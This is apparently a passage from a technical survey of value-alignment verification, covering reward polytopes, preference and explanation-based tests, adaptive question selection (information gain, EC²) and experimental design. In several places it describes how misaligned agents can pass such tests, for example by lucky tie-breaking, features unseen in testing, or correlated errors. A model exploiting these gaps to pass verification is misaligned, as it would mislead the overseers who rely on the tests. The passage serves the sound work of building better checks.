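The number of questions depends on what the agent can report. In the table, d is the largest number of states a single action can lead to.

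| What the tester can ask for | Questions needed | In the six-square grid |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's weights | 1 | 1 |
| Its reward in a chosen state | at most k | 2 |
| Its values for states and actions | at most k(d + 1) | 4 |
| Its preferences between trajectories | depends on the surviving inequalities | 2 |

A reward report gives one linear equation in the weights, so k independent reports determine all of them. Value reports take longer because the tester must first work out the reward:

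R′(s) = Q′(s, a) − γE[V′(s′)]

Here Q′(s, a) is the total reward the agent expects after taking action a in state s, and V′(s′) is the agent's value for the next state. That takes one question about the action and up to d questions about the states that might follow. Once the tester has the weights, they check the inequalities.

A *trajectory* is a particular path through the environment. On the grid, two preference questions, each comparing a pair of trajectories, verify any rational agent that shares the two features. The first is whether the agent prefers the detour to the shortcut. The second is whether, from the bottom left, it prefers to go straight to the goal or bump into a wall first. The tester should let the agent answer "no preference" and count that as a failure, because an agent with zero weights would otherwise have to choose at random and would pass one time in four.

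When actions have random results, a single trajectory seldom has the same feature counts as a policy, so the tester may need more pairs. Brown and colleagues argue that a logarithmic number of random pairs is enough, because each answer halves the volume of remaining weights on average. At that rate, ten answers would leave about a thousandth of the original volume.

A small remaining volume does not guarantee good behaviour, though, as an experiment by Brown and Niekum shows. They looked for the fewest examples that would teach a learner the right policy. An earlier method adds examples until the volume stops shrinking, while theirs, *Set Cover Optimal Teaching* (SCOT), adds them until they cover every surviving inequality. On 20 random nine-by-nine grids with eight features, the volume method picked five to eight examples on average, and its learners chose the wrong action in 19–31% of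 states. SCOT picked 17 examples, and its learners chose the wrong action in 0.7% of states. SCOT took about a second, while the volume method took between nine minutes and nearly three hours.

One cause of the failure is that showing two equally good actions in the same state confines the weights to a flat slice. The slice has zero volume, so the volume method stops even if many possible weights remain.

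### Covering the inequalities with few questions

One question can cover several inequalities. In an example from Bharti and colleagues, a game board has six slots, each empty or holding one of four kinds of diamond. The player should take the diamond with the most edges, or the rightmost one if there is a tie. There are 15,624 possible boards, but two are enough if the player scores each slot by a weighted sum of its position and its number of edges.

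On one board, the diamond with the most edges is in slot 1 and a diamond with one edge fewer is in slot 6. A player who takes the one in slot 1 values an extra edge more than five positions. On the other board, two diamonds tie for the most edges, and a player who takes the right-hand one favours positions further right. Bharti and colleagues chose these boards to teach the rule, but the boards work equally well as a test because the player's choices establish the same inequalities.

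Finding the smallest set of questions that covers every surviving inequality is a *set cover* problem. Bharti and colleagues prove that finding the smallest teaching set for such a player is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly. The usual substitute is a greedy method, which repeatedly adds the question that covers the most uncovered inequalities. Suppose question X covers inequalities 1, 2 and 3, Y covers 4, 5 and 6, and Z covers 2, 3, 4 and 5. The greedy method picks Z first and then needs both X and Y, although X and Y alone would be enough.

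The greedy rule has one guarantee for the size of a complete suite and another for how much a suite of fixed size covers:

- **Complete coverage.** If no question covers more than m inequalities, the greedy suite is at most 1 + ln m times as large as the smallest one. A question about a state with four moves, one of them right, covers at most three, so the factor is about 2.1. Bharti and colleagues give the factor as log(|A| − 1), where |A| is the number of actions. That leaves out the 1, and for two actions it would be zero.
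- **Fixed budget.** If the tester can afford only n questions, the greedy choice covers at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, as many inequalities as the best n questions would.

The 1 − 1/e guarantee applies to the fixed-budget problem, although Brown and Niekum apply it to the number of demonstrations. It is also weak for a verification test, because each surviving inequality excludes some misaligned weights that the others allow. Leaving even one inequality uncovered therefore lets some misaligned agents pass.

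### Tests that only watch actions

Often a tester can put an agent in a state and see what it does, but cannot ask about its weights or preferences. Brown and colleagues try three ways of picking the states:

- **Critical states.** Pick every state where the best action beats the average action by more than a threshold t.
- **Set-cover teaching.** Use SCOT to pick trajectories that cover the inequalities, then ask for the agent's action at each state along them.
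- **Polytope states.** Ask only about the states that produced the surviving inequalities.

In each case the agent passes if all its actions are optimal under the intended reward. An exactly aligned agent therefore never fails, but a misaligned one can pass. The inequalities assume that the agent will follow the intended policy after its first move, but its choice of that move depends on what it plans to do next.

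For example, on the six-square grid, the polytope method would test the top right corner to check that w₁ < 2.539w₀. It could use any of the five squares to check that w₀ < 0, since all of them produce that inequality, and Brown and colleagues keep one duplicate arbitrarily. Suppose they keep the bottom right corner. An agent with weights (1, −1) gets the most reward by staying on white squares forever. For this agent, three of the four moves in the top right corner are equally good, as are all four in the bottom right. If it breaks ties at random, it makes the right move in both corners one time in 12, even though it would never choose to enter the goal. Testing the bottom left square would expose this agent, because the right move there is to enter the goal. A tester can avoid this problem by choosing, among duplicates, a state where the wrong values make the right move a poor choice.

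Brown and colleagues also compare the tests on an island where the agent earns 50 for reaching the goal and loses 1 on land and 50 in water. Two preference questions are enough to verify any rational agent. One compares reaching the goal with crossing more land, and the other compares land with water. The polytope method likewise picks two states. SCOT picks a trajectory near the water that includes several unnecessary states, and the critical-state method produces many redundant questions.

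The larger comparison uses random grids and agents with random reward weights. Checking an agent's weights directly or asking for its trajectory preferences caught every misaligned agent. Among the methods that use only the agent's actions, SCOT was the most accurate, though it occasionally passed a misaligned agent. The polytope method needed fewer questions but had more false passes. The critical-state method needed the most questions, and its test suites grew with the grid even when the reward was no more complex. Its results also depended heavily on t.

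The tests may perform worse than these rates on agents whose values are only slightly wrong. Agents with random weights will often have values far from the intended ones, while the CoinRun agent's goal matched the intended one throughout training.

### When the tester cannot write down the weights

People can seldom state their own reward weights, but they can say which of two trajectories they prefer. In a simulated driving task, Brown and colleagues first collect such preferences with an algorithm that chooses informative pairs. They then turn the answers into a test:

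1. Remove repeated questions.
2. Estimate the tester's weights from all the answers, and drop any question where the two trajectories differ by less than ε in estimated reward. An ε-aligned agent might reasonably get those wrong.
3. Remove redundant questions by linear programming.

The researchers counted a reward as aligned if it gave the right answer to every suitable question from a pool of over 1,000. With a simulated person answering, the best tests classified every candidate reward correctly by this standard, and one of them kept only six of the 100 original questions. Collecting more than 50 answers brought little further improvement. The experiment shows that six questions can match the results of a much longer test, but it doesn't show whether passing the longer test predicts good driving.

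More questions can make a test worse. When Brown and colleagues generated random questions and answered them with the estimated weights, the test became so strict that almost no reward passed. Many questions compared two bad trajectories. An agent that would never choose either trajectory can rank them wrongly without doing harm in that environment.

In a pilot study, the researchers supplied the preferences themselves. They labelled a reward as aligned if the best trajectory under it looked reasonable, a procedure they call "unjustified" because it ignores situations that a sensible driver rarely reaches. The highest accuracy for any ε tested was 72%. Guessing would have scored about 50%, since they had aimed for a balanced mix of aligned and misaligned rewards. As ε rose, false fails became rarer and false passes more common, so a tester who mainly wants to avoid false passes might choose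 a lower ε than the most accurate one.

Panigrahi and Patnaik (2022), in *[Re] Value Alignment Verification*, reimplemented the method and tested it on gridworlds with more actions and rewards that were not linear in the features. They report high accuracy and low rates of both false passes and false fails. This is good evidence that the original gridworld results hold up and that the method still works with some departure from linear rewards. It does not show whether the method works with human preferences, where the original results were weakest.

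### Verifying an agent for every environment

The polytope depends on what actions lead to, so passing in one environment proves nothing about another. If the tester knows all the environments in advance, they can pool the inequalities from all of them. Brown and colleagues' two-query theorem goes much further. It covers every environment with the same states and the same intended reward, and it does not need linear features. The test works as follows:

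1. Rescale the intended rewards so that the best state is worth 1 and the worst 0. Set a tolerance τ = ε(1 − γ)/2.
2. In every other state, offer the agent a choice between staying put and a gamble. The gamble leads to the best state with probability α and to the worst state otherwise, and the agent then remains there.
3. In the first environment, set α to the state's rescaled reward minus τ, or to 0 if that is negative. The agent should stay.
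4. In the second environment, set α to the rescaled reward plus τ, or to 1 if that is higher. The agent should gamble.

Suppose a state is worth 0.6, γ = 0.9 and ε = 1, so τ = 0.05. The agent should refuse a 55% chance of the best state but accept a 65% chance. Doing both shows that it values the state between 0.55 and 0.65.

If the agent gives the right answers in every state, its rescaled reward is within τ of the intended one everywhere. Errors of at most τ per step add up to at most τ/(1 − γ) = ε/2. The agent can therefore undervalue the best policy by at most ε/2 and overvalue its own by at most ε/2, so its policy is at most ε worse than the best one under the intended reward.

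The count of two queries is misleading because each query asks for a whole policy. With 1,000 states, the tester has to check 1,996 choices. An otherwise perfect agent that slips at random on 0.1% of choices would pass only about 14% of the time.

The tolerance also shrinks as the agent looks further ahead. With ε still at 1, raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 cuts τ from 0.05 to 0.005. The theorem is meant to cover environments with different discount factors, but it does so only if the tester sets τ using the highest one. If the tester uses τ = 0.05 and the agent then works in an environment with γ = 0.99, the proof only limits the loss to 10 instead of 1.

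Although Brown and colleagues say the test "determines" ε-alignment, the proof only shows that passing is sufficient, so an aligned agent can still fail. In the example above, suppose an agent's rewards match the intended ones except that it values one state at 0.68 instead of 0.6. It stays in that state when offered a 65% chance of the best one, so it fails the test. But an error of 0.08 in one state can reduce its expected return by at most 0.08/(1 − 0.9) = 0.8, which is below the limit of 1, so the agent is ε-aligned in every environment with that discount factor. The theorem controls false passes but does not limit false fails, so it does not fully solve the original minimisation problem.

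Even the guarantee against false passes does not cover an agent that values all states equally, because the proof divides by the difference between the agent's highest and lowest rewards, which is zero in this case. Such an agent is indifferent between staying and gambling, so it would pass if it happened to break ties the right way.

### Asking the agent to explain its reward

REVEALE, Mahmud and colleagues' method from the self-driving example, uses explanations instead of choices. *Verification and Validation of AI Systems Using Explanations*, a 2024 follow-up by Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, gives a sample answer for a pedestrian with dogs: 0.25 for the pedestrian, 0.15 for the dogs, 0.5 for the combination and 0.1 for being an object. The figure for dogs is too low, so the tester should reject this explanation.

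If the tester rejects an explanation, the system offers another from a different reward function that fits the data. The tester either says which of the two explanations is closer to the right reasoning or supplies the correct one. The system then updates its reward and repeats the test until it passes, so REVEALE repairs misaligned rewards as well as detecting them.

For a linear reward, Mahmud and colleagues prove that one exact explanation from the tester is enough. The explanation is the gradient of w·φ with respect to the features, which is w, so this is in effect the one-question case from the table above. A *saliency map* reports the size of each contribution but not its sign, so with k features it leaves up to 2ᵏ possibilities, or 32 for five features.

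The missing signs caused serious problems in the experiments. The table gives the average reward in new environments after the tester ranked pairs of explanations.

| Task | No explanations | Gradients | Saliency maps | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid water | −6.33 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Stop for people and dogs | −4.19 | −2.01 | −15.6 | −2.00 |
| Avoid lava, absent from training | −7.72 | −2.50 | −5.50 | −2.50 |
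| Choose safe roads | −6.20 | −4.41 | −4.51 | −3.58 |
| Collect coins, avoid enemies | 0.00 | 29.11 | 28.57 | 29.34 |

On the task with dogs, saliency maps did much worse than no explanations. They showed that dogs mattered but not whether meeting one was good or bad. More training data did not make up for a lack of explanations. Accuracy stopped improving after 128 trajectories for linear rewards and 1,024 for non-linear ones, because the extra trajectories contained nothing new about the situations that caused problems.

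Mahmud and colleagues criticise Brown and colleagues' tests for checking only situations that occur in training. That is fair for a polytope built from the training environment, but the tester can build one for another environment, and the two-environment theorem covers all environments. REVEALE's advantage is that the tester doesn't have to think of the new situation first. However, it needs a reward function that it can inspect, so it can't test an agent that consists only of a policy. The follow-up lists reducing the number of questions and giving formal guarantees when the person judging the explanations makes mistakes as unsolved problems.

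### If the agent has other features or is not rational

An agent's rationality lets a tester generalise from a few answers to untested states. An agent that has learned to act well in familiar states but blunders elsewhere can pass without having any consistent weights. Brown and colleagues suggest using the ε version of the preference test for agents that are only roughly rational, and leave a fuller treatment to future work.

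They regard the shared linear features as their biggest assumption and offer several replies to objections. One is that the features can be as complex as necessary, because a neural network can learn them, with the weighted sum as its last layer. This addresses the worry that weighted sums are too simple, but the features must still be shared. Two networks trained separately may learn different features, and the weights from one would then be meaningless when applied to the features of the other.

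One defence of assuming that the tester and agent share features is that some robots notice when their features cannot explain a person's input and ask for new ones. This helps when a cooperative robot lacks a feature, but not when the agent has an extra feature that the tester doesn't know about. For example, an agent with weights of −1 for white, −3 for grey and +100 for blue would pass every test on the six-square grid, which has no blue squares, but might abandon its task when it first sees a blue square.

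Their remaining reply is that a test can still be useful even if the tester's features only approximate the tester's values. They cite the pilot study as tentative evidence, but its 72% accuracy is weak support.

More recent work questions both the features and how far such tests extend. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates what a value means from how much an agent cares about it. For a traveller, efficiency might mean a shorter journey time, and the traveller's *value system* determines how that trades off against other values. The paper aims to learn an agent's values rather than verify them, but a tester could borrow the separation by checking that the agent means the same thing by "efficiency" as the tester does before comparing weights.

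*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) proves that no verification method can be sound (no false passes), complete (no false fails) and tractable (runs in a reasonable time) for every system and specification. The result allows for easier special cases, such as the aligned reward polytope. If the agent's weights are readable, the features are shared and each state has a single right action, checking the inequalities is quick and gives no false passes or false fails.

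## Choosing questions one at a time

A tester who has worked out a polytope can pick the whole suite before the system answers anything. The tester can also look at each answer before choosing the next question. For example, if the office assistant gets Q3 wrong, only B and C remain. Both also fail Q5, so asking it next would add no information, but Q4 would distinguish them.

The standard method is a loop:

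1. Give each candidate value function a probability. With no evidence, A, B, C and D might get 25% each.
2. Score every available question by how much its answer should tell the tester.
3. Ask the question with the highest score.
4. Multiply each candidate's probability by the chance that it would produce the observed answer, then rescale the results so that they add up to 1. This is Bayes' rule.
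5. Stop if the chance of a wrong verdict is below the chosen limit. Otherwise go back to step 2.

Most of the research is about the score in step 2.

### Information gain

*Entropy* measures the tester's uncertainty in bits:

H = −Σ p log₂ p, summed over the possibilities

Four equally likely candidates have an entropy of 2 bits, and a single candidate known to be correct has an entropy of 0. The *information gain* of a question is the expected fall in entropy from asking it. The statistician Dennis Lindley proposed this measure in 1956 to value scientific experiments.

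Suppose the tester wants to identify the assistant's values and starts with A, B, C and D equally likely, which is 2 bits of uncertainty. Either answer to Q3 leaves two equally likely candidates, or 1 bit of uncertainty, so Q3 provides 1 bit of information. A right answer to Q5 (25% likely) leaves only A. A wrong answer (75% likely) leaves B, C and D, or 1.58 bits of uncertainty. Q5 therefore provides 2 − 0.75 × 1.58 = 0.81 bits on average.

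For verification, the uncertainty about whether the assistant is A starts at 0.81 bits, because A has a probability of 25%. Q5 removes all of it. A wrong answer to Q3 rules out A, but a right answer leaves A and D equally likely, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. The average uncertainty after Q3 is 0.5 bits, so Q3 removes only 0.31 bits.

| Question | Gain for identification | Gain for verification |
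|---|---|---|
| Q1 | 0 | 0 |
| Q2 | 0.81 | 0.12 |
| Q3 | 1 | 0.31 |
| Q4 | 1 | 0.31 |
| Q5 | 0.81 | 0.81 |

The score therefore has to match the decision the tester is making. Verifying the assistant takes 1.5 questions on average if the tester starts with Q3, but only one if the tester starts with Q5. Identifying the assistant takes 2.25 questions on average if the tester starts with Q5, instead of two.

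The best opening question also depends on the starting probabilities. If A starts at 70% and the others at 10% each, Q5 becomes the best opening question for identification too, with a gain of 0.88 bits against 0.72 for Q3. Starting with Q5 cuts the average test length to 1.5 questions, because the test usually ends after the first answer.

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, make a similar point about the comparisons that people label to train reward models. Many existing methods focus on reducing uncertainty about the reward itself. But if the reward difference between two answers lies somewhere between 1 and 5, the first answer is certainly better, and another label would not change that. If the difference lies between −0.5 and 0.5, the range is narrower but the better answer is still unknown, and Zhao and Jun's method concentrates its labels on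 pairs like this. It ranks every pair correctly with probability at least 1 − δ, where the user sets δ, provided that no pair is exactly tied and their model of the labels is right. On real preference data, it learned from fewer labels than existing methods.

### From binary search to questions people can answer

*Generalised binary search* uses a simpler score, the total probability of the candidates that the answer is expected to eliminate. Q3 always eliminates 50%. Q5 eliminates 75% a quarter of the time and 25% otherwise, or 37.5% on average. With yes/no questions and no slips, this score ranks questions the same way as information gain does for identification, because both scores rise as the split gets more even.

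Binary search is very efficient when the unknown is a single trade-off. Stanford's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences*, a set of course slides, uses it to find how someone weighs missed diseases against false alarms. A tester could use the same method to find how long a delay the assistant would accept to protect customers' addresses. If the answer is between 0 and 1,000 minutes, ten questions narrow it to a range of about one minute.

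In 2017, Dorsa Sadigh and colleagues extended the idea to robots that learn reward weights by asking a person to compare two trajectories. People make mistakes, so an answer doesn't eliminate any weights outright. It only reduces their probability. *Volume removal* picks the comparison that should take away the most probability before rescaling:

score = E[1 − P(answer | w)]

According to Stanford's slides, a simulated car that learned from questions of this kind drove erratically at first, stayed in its lane after 30 questions and avoided collisions after 70.

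In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) found a flaw in the volume removal score. If the two trajectories in a question are identical, the person picks each one half the time, whatever their values. Either answer then halves the probability of every w, which counts as removing half the volume, the highest possible score for a two-way question. But rescaling restores the original probabilities, so the answer gives no information about the person's values. Volume removal worked in practice only because the search for the highest-scoring question usually stopped at a more useful one. Even then, it tended to offer nearly identical options, such as a robot reaching for a plate at 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second.

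Information gain avoids the flaw. It has an equivalent form, where w stands for the person's values:

gain = H(answer) − E[H(answer | w)]

The first term is high when the tester can't predict the answer. The second is low when someone with known values would answer reliably. A question with two identical options scores 1 − 1 = 0 bits. If half the candidates would certainly choose one option and half the other, the question scores 1 − 0 = 1 bit.

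In Bıyık and colleagues' simulations, information gain learned the weights faster than volume removal in all four environments. They also asked people 15 questions chosen by each method. Fifteen participants did two simulated tasks, and 12 worked with a real robot. Participants found the information-gain questions easier in every task, and in the two simulated tasks they also preferred the behaviour the robot learned from those questions.

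A comparison between trajectories is only one kind of question. In *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018), a designer chooses between reward functions by looking at the behaviour each produces. In the paper's example, Alice wants an agent to book cheap flights, but would pay $5 to avoid a stop and $3 to avoid flying overnight. She adjusts the reward until the agent picks the best flight on offer, a $7 nonstop. The agent never picked a bad overnight flight while she was adjusting the reward, so she forgets to penalise overnight flights, and it later books one.

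To prevent this, the method asks Alice to choose between two reward functions, neither of which leads to the $7 flight. One leads to a $6 overnight flight and the other to an $8 daytime flight. She chooses the second, which shows how she feels about flying overnight. Her choice of the best flight could not have shown this.

In tests with simulated designers and a million candidate reward functions, questions chosen by information gain did much better than random ones, and the advantage grew as the test went on. The method failed when the true reward was non-linear but the candidates were all linear. Entropy fell to a low level, indicating little remaining uncertainty, but the agent behaved badly in new environments.

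In all these experiments, a machine questions a person. A value test reverses the roles, but the calculation is the same except that it accounts for the system's mistakes instead of the person's. The comparisons date from 2017 to 2019 and use simple rewards. They are the main reason information gain became the usual score for such problems.

### When information gain picks the wrong questions

Golovin, Krause and Ray (2010), in *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations*, show that greedy questioning can use far more questions than necessary when the tester only needs to know whether a system has the intended values. In one of their cases, all candidates are equally likely and each question singles out a different one. With 100 candidates and 100 questions, for example, the tester can verify the system by asking only the question that singles out the intended values. But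 if the tester scores questions by how well they identify the system's values, all 100 score the same, and the tester may ask about 50 on average before learning whether the system has the intended ones.

Scoring questions by the verdict fixes this case but not another, which a control question illustrates. Suppose a system has one of 1,024 value functions, and half of all systems mix up "yes" and "no". A control question with an obvious answer reveals whether this system does. Ten more questions can then each halve the number of remaining value functions, so 11 questions are enough to identify the right one.

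A greedy tester never finds this plan. The control question scores zero because it gives no information about values. Each of the ten halving questions also scores zero at first, because "yes" indicates one half of the list if the system is normal and the other half if it is mixed up. If the tester also has questions that check one value function at a time and are unaffected by the mix-up, those score slightly above zero, so the tester works through them and needs about 512 of them on average.

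The trouble is that the control question makes the others more valuable. Golovin and Krause (2010), in *Adaptive Submodularity*, define a property that rules this out. A score is *adaptive submodular* if the expected benefit of a question never rises as more answers come in. If ψ is a set of answers so far, ψ′ is the same set with more answers added, and Δ(q | ψ) is the expected benefit of question q after ψ, then

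Δ(q | ψ) ≥ Δ(q | ψ′)

Information gain about the verdict breaks this rule in the control-question case, because a halving question yields 0 bits before the tester knows how the system uses "yes" and 1 bit afterward.

Golovin and colleagues' alternative is EC², short for *equivalence class edge cutting*:

1. Group the candidates by the verdict they should receive.
2. Draw an edge between every two candidates in different groups. Its weight is the product of their probabilities.
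3. An answer cuts an edge if it rules out at least one of the two candidates. Ask the question that should cut the most weight.
4. Stop when no edges remain, since all the surviving candidates then deserve the same verdict.

To verify the office assistant, the tester draws three edges, from A to each of B, C and D. The edges have equal weight when A, B, C and D are equally likely. Q5 cuts all three edges whatever the answer. Q3 cuts all three if the answer is wrong, because that rules out A, but only two if it is right, so it cuts 2.5 on average. Q2 cuts 1.5 on average. In the control-question case, the control question cuts about three-quarters of the edges because it rules out half the possible systems, while checking a single value function cuts under 1%.

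### What the greedy guarantees cover

Because EC² is adaptive submodular, a tester can choose each question greedily and, for a fixed number of questions, achieve on average at least 63% of what the best adaptive strategy would. Golovin and Krause prove this guarantee, which matches the one for greedily chosen fixed suites. A greedy test twice as long achieves at least 86% of what the best test of the original length would. If errors in the starting probabilities distort the scores, but the tester still always picks a question at least half as good as the best one, the guarantee falls from 63% to 39%.

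Golovin and Krause had to weaken their guarantee on how many questions it takes to finish. They originally claimed that the greedy strategy needs at most 1 + ln(Q/η) times as many questions as the best strategy, where Q is the total to be covered and η is the smallest amount that can be left uncovered. The bound that Golovin and colleagues gave for EC² depends on this claim. In 2017, Feng Nan and Venkatesh Saligrama pointed out an error in the proof, and Golovin and Krause replaced the factor with its square.

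*Minimum Cost Adaptive Submodular Cover* (Al-Thani, Cui and Nagarajan, 2022) then proved a bound of 4(1 + ln(Q/η)). *Lower Bound on the Greedy Approximation Ratio for Adaptive Submodular Cover* (Harris and Nagarajan, 2024) showed that the squared version is false. It gives a four-question case where the squared version implies that greedy choices are optimal, but they cost 15% more than the best strategy. A computer search found a case where they cost 30% more.

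With 1,000 equally likely candidates, one of which is intended, EC² could use up to about 32 times as many questions as the best strategy under the 2022 bound. The bound is useless for planning a budget, but it shows that this factor grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates, whereas the waste in the control-question case grows almost in proportion to that number.

The guarantees compare EC² only with the best strategy for the same candidates and questions, so they don't make up for gaps in either.

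### Noisy answers and stopping rules

Suppose that the assistant, whatever its values, gives the opposite of the answer those values imply 10% of the time, independently on each question. Q3's gain for identification then falls from 1 bit to 0.53, and Q5's gain for verification falls from 0.81 to 0.41. The verdict also becomes unreliable, because if the tester asks only one question like Q5, A fails 10% of the time and B, C and D each pass 10% of the time.

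Asking several such questions reduces the errors, and the rule for combining the answers decides which error falls most:

| Rule | False passes | False fails | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One question | 10% | 10% | 1 |
| Majority of three | 2.8% | 2.8% | 3 |
| All three right | 0.1% | 27.1% | 3 |
| Continue until right or wrong answers lead by two | 1.2% | 1.2% | 2.4 on average |

The last rule is adaptive. It stops after two answers if they agree, which happens 82% of the time, and uses extra questions only for systems whose answers conflict. It therefore makes fewer errors than the majority of three, with fewer questions on average.

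A tester can also pass the assistant once the probability of A reaches a threshold such as 95%, but this does not limit false passes to 5%. If A starts at 90%, one right answer to Q5 raises it to 98.8% and ends the test, yet a misaligned assistant would answer Q5 correctly 10% of the time. To limit false passes whatever the starting probabilities, the tester has to compare how likely the answers are under A and under each other candidate. Under the lead-by-two rule, a passing system's answers are 81 times as likely from A as from any other candidate.

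Bıyık and colleagues propose stopping when the information from the best remaining question isn't worth the effort of asking it. They prove that this rule is optimal when the aim is to learn all of someone's reward weights, but it can fail when the aim is a verdict. In the control-question case, each question provides almost no information at first, so the tester would stop immediately, even if asking 11 questions were well worth the effort.

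Sometimes no stopping rule can reach the target, because with noisy tests some chance of error can remain even after the tester has used every question in the pool (*Near-optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Correlated and Noisy Tests*, 2016). Golovin and colleagues therefore aim only to reach the verdict that the whole pool would have given, using as few questions as possible.

They tried a faster approximation of EC² on a problem close to a value test. The task was to work out which of four economic theories best describes how someone chooses between gambles. With simulated people who made errors, the approximation identified the right theory more often than information gain, which beat random questions. Generalised binary search did worse than random questions. Information gain was marginally ahead of the approximation when the theories' parameters were also uncertain, so the guarantee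 for EC² doesn't make it the best choice in every practical case. They then asked 11 real people 30 questions each and classified seven of them as maximising their expected winnings.

### Why repeated runs may not count as separate answers

The figures in the table assume that errors are independent, but they may not be across three runs of one language model on the same prompt. If the model misreads a phrase in Q5, it will probably misread it every time. With the randomness in its output turned off, the three runs may be identical.

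Suppose a misaligned model has a 5% chance of a lasting misunderstanding that makes it answer Q5 correctly on every run, and otherwise answers correctly by accident often enough to bring its overall chance of passing a single run to 10%. A majority of three runs then gives 5.8% false passes, compared with 2.8% if the runs were independent. More runs cannot bring the rate below 5%.

Asking different questions that test the same conflict of values is safer. A tester could replace the customers' addresses in Q5 with patients' records or employees' salaries, and start a new conversation each time so that earlier answers don't influence later ones. Errors may still be correlated, for example if the model recognises all three as privacy tests. EC² can allow for this if the tester lists each kind of lasting error as a separate version of a candidate, such as "B" and "B that misreads Q5", and puts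 both in the same group. The guarantee then holds only if the tester has listed the right errors and estimated their probabilities correctly.

### Neural reward models

The loop is straightforward with four candidates, or even a million, but a neural reward model has far too many possible parameter settings to list. Even a bell-shaped (Gaussian) approximation to their probabilities needs a number for every pair of parameters. A small network with two hidden layers of 64 units has 4,096 parameters between those layers alone, which makes almost 17 million pairs.

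A common shortcut is to train an *ensemble* of perhaps five networks on the same answers and ask questions on which they disagree. This multiplies the computation needed for training, and five networks are a small sample of those that could fit the answers. If they all share a mistake, they agree on the questions that would reveal it, so those questions score zero for disagreement.

Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, offer a cheaper method called PreferenceEKF:

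1. Train the network briefly on a few answers and record how its parameters move.
2. Find the 200 directions that best describe this movement, and allow the parameters to vary only along them.
3. Keep a Gaussian distribution over positions in this smaller space. It needs 40,000 numbers.
4. After each new answer, update the distribution with an *extended Kalman filter*, a method from robotics for tracking something through noisy measurements. The update uses only the newest answer, whereas an ensemble has to retrain on all of them.
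5. Draw 100 networks from the distribution and use them to estimate the information gain of each possible question.

Zhou and Biyik gave each method 60 simulated preference answers on each of 12 robot-control and navigation tasks. On average, PreferenceEKF predicted further preferences at least as well as the four alternatives. It was about five times as fast as an ensemble and over 40 times as fast as a method that samples the settings of the network's last layer. It kept its lead when every method used only five networks, so the larger sample does not fully explain that lead.

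They also compared information gain with two simpler scores, which pick the questions with the most disagreement or the least predictable answers. Information gain was the only one of the three that did at least as well as random questions with all five methods. However, agents trained on the resulting reward models performed about equally well on these tasks whichever method had chosen the questions, even though some of the reward models predicted preferences better.

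For a value test, the Gaussian approximation may be a bigger problem than the computation. A Gaussian has a single peak, but a tester often wants to distinguish two quite different goals, such as "get the coin" and "go right", with little probability in between. Zhou and Biyik ran into a version of this problem when they used answers from a crowd of people with differing preferences, and none of the methods predicted those answers well. The method also can't represent a value function that lies outside its 200 directions, however many answers support it. It is unclear whether the approach works for reward models the size of a large language model.

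Other work on neural networks aims to choose several questions at a time. For example, *Scalable Batch-Mode Deep Bayesian Active Learning via Equivalence Class Annealing* (2021) builds on EC². Stanford's slides describe a method for language models that uses only the last layer and scores comparisons by Fisher information, a measure of how precisely an answer lets us estimate an unknown parameter.

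### Adaptive questioning or a fixed suite

Choosing questions adaptively can greatly reduce the number needed to identify an assistant's values. Golovin and Krause compare the advantage to that of binary search over checking items one by one. If the assistant's tolerance for delay could be any of 1,000 levels, an adaptive test finds it with ten questions, while a fixed suite that works for every level needs 999, one for each boundary between neighbouring levels.

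For verification, the advantage mostly disappears. The tester can verify that the tolerance is at the intended level with two questions, one just above that level and one just below. More generally, if answers are free of slips and only one set of answers counts as aligned, the first wrong answer ends the test, and the tester knows in advance which question follows each right answer. An adaptive verification test is then a fixed list that stops at the first failure, so it saves questions only on systems that fail.

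Adaptive tests also make systems harder to compare. If one assistant answers Q2 and Q4 and another answers Q3 and Q5, their raw scores aren't directly comparable. Adaptive exams for people use item response theory, which uses a statistical model to put questions of different difficulty on one scale. The comparison then depends on that model being right.

Delay can matter more than the number of questions. If a human judge takes a day to mark each answer, ten adaptive questions take ten days, while ten judges could mark a fixed suite of ten questions in one day. A compromise is to choose a batch, wait for the answers and then choose another. Zhao and Jun regard this as more realistic for large labelling projects. The tester has to score the batch as a whole, because the two questions with the highest individual scores may be near-duplicates.

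A fixed suite is also easier to reuse, because every system gets the same questions. An adaptive test that asks each system ten yes/no questions may need up to 1,023 different questions to cover every path. Checking its error rates requires testing all the paths, including those only an unusual system would take.

An evaluator can combine the two approaches by using a fixed suite to decide whether each system passes, then asking adaptive questions of those that fail. In the office example, without slips, every assistant would answer Q5. Only those that fail it would need one or two more questions to show whether they are B, C or D.

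## Choosing a fixed set of questions by optimal experimental design

A tester who wants a fixed suite has to choose every question before seeing any answers. If the system's answers have no noise, the polytope method supplies the questions. If they are noisy, no single answer rules out any weights, so the tester has to predict how much the whole set of answers will narrow them down. Statisticians call this *optimal experimental design* and have long used it in chemistry and drug trials. Researchers who train reward models now use it to decide which pairs of answers people should compare.

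### What one comparison reveals

The calculation uses the usual logistic formula for noisy choices, called the *Bradley-Terry model* after a 1952 paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. If w·φ is again the reward of an option, and x is the features of option 1 minus those of option 2, the system picks option 1 with probability

p = 1/(1 + e^(−w·x))

*Fisher information* measures how precisely the answer pins down w. It takes three steps to derive:

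1. Let y be 1 if the system picks option 1 and 0 otherwise. The log of the answer's probability is y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p).
2. A small change in w changes p at the rate p(1 − p)x, so it changes the log-probability at the rate (y − p)x.
3. Fisher information is the average outer product of that rate with itself. The average of (y − p)² is p(1 − p), so the information is p(1 − p)xxᵀ.

The outer product xxᵀ is a square table with xᵢxⱼ in row i and column j. Information from separate answers adds up, so a suite's information matrix is M = Σ p(1 − p)xxᵀ. With enough answers, the inverse M⁻¹ gives the variances and covariances of the estimated weights.

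A useful comparison therefore needs a large feature difference and an uncertain answer. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, give the example of a chess match between a world champion and a beginner, which reveals little about how good either player is. The two requirements conflict when there is only one feature, as this table shows for a weight of 1:

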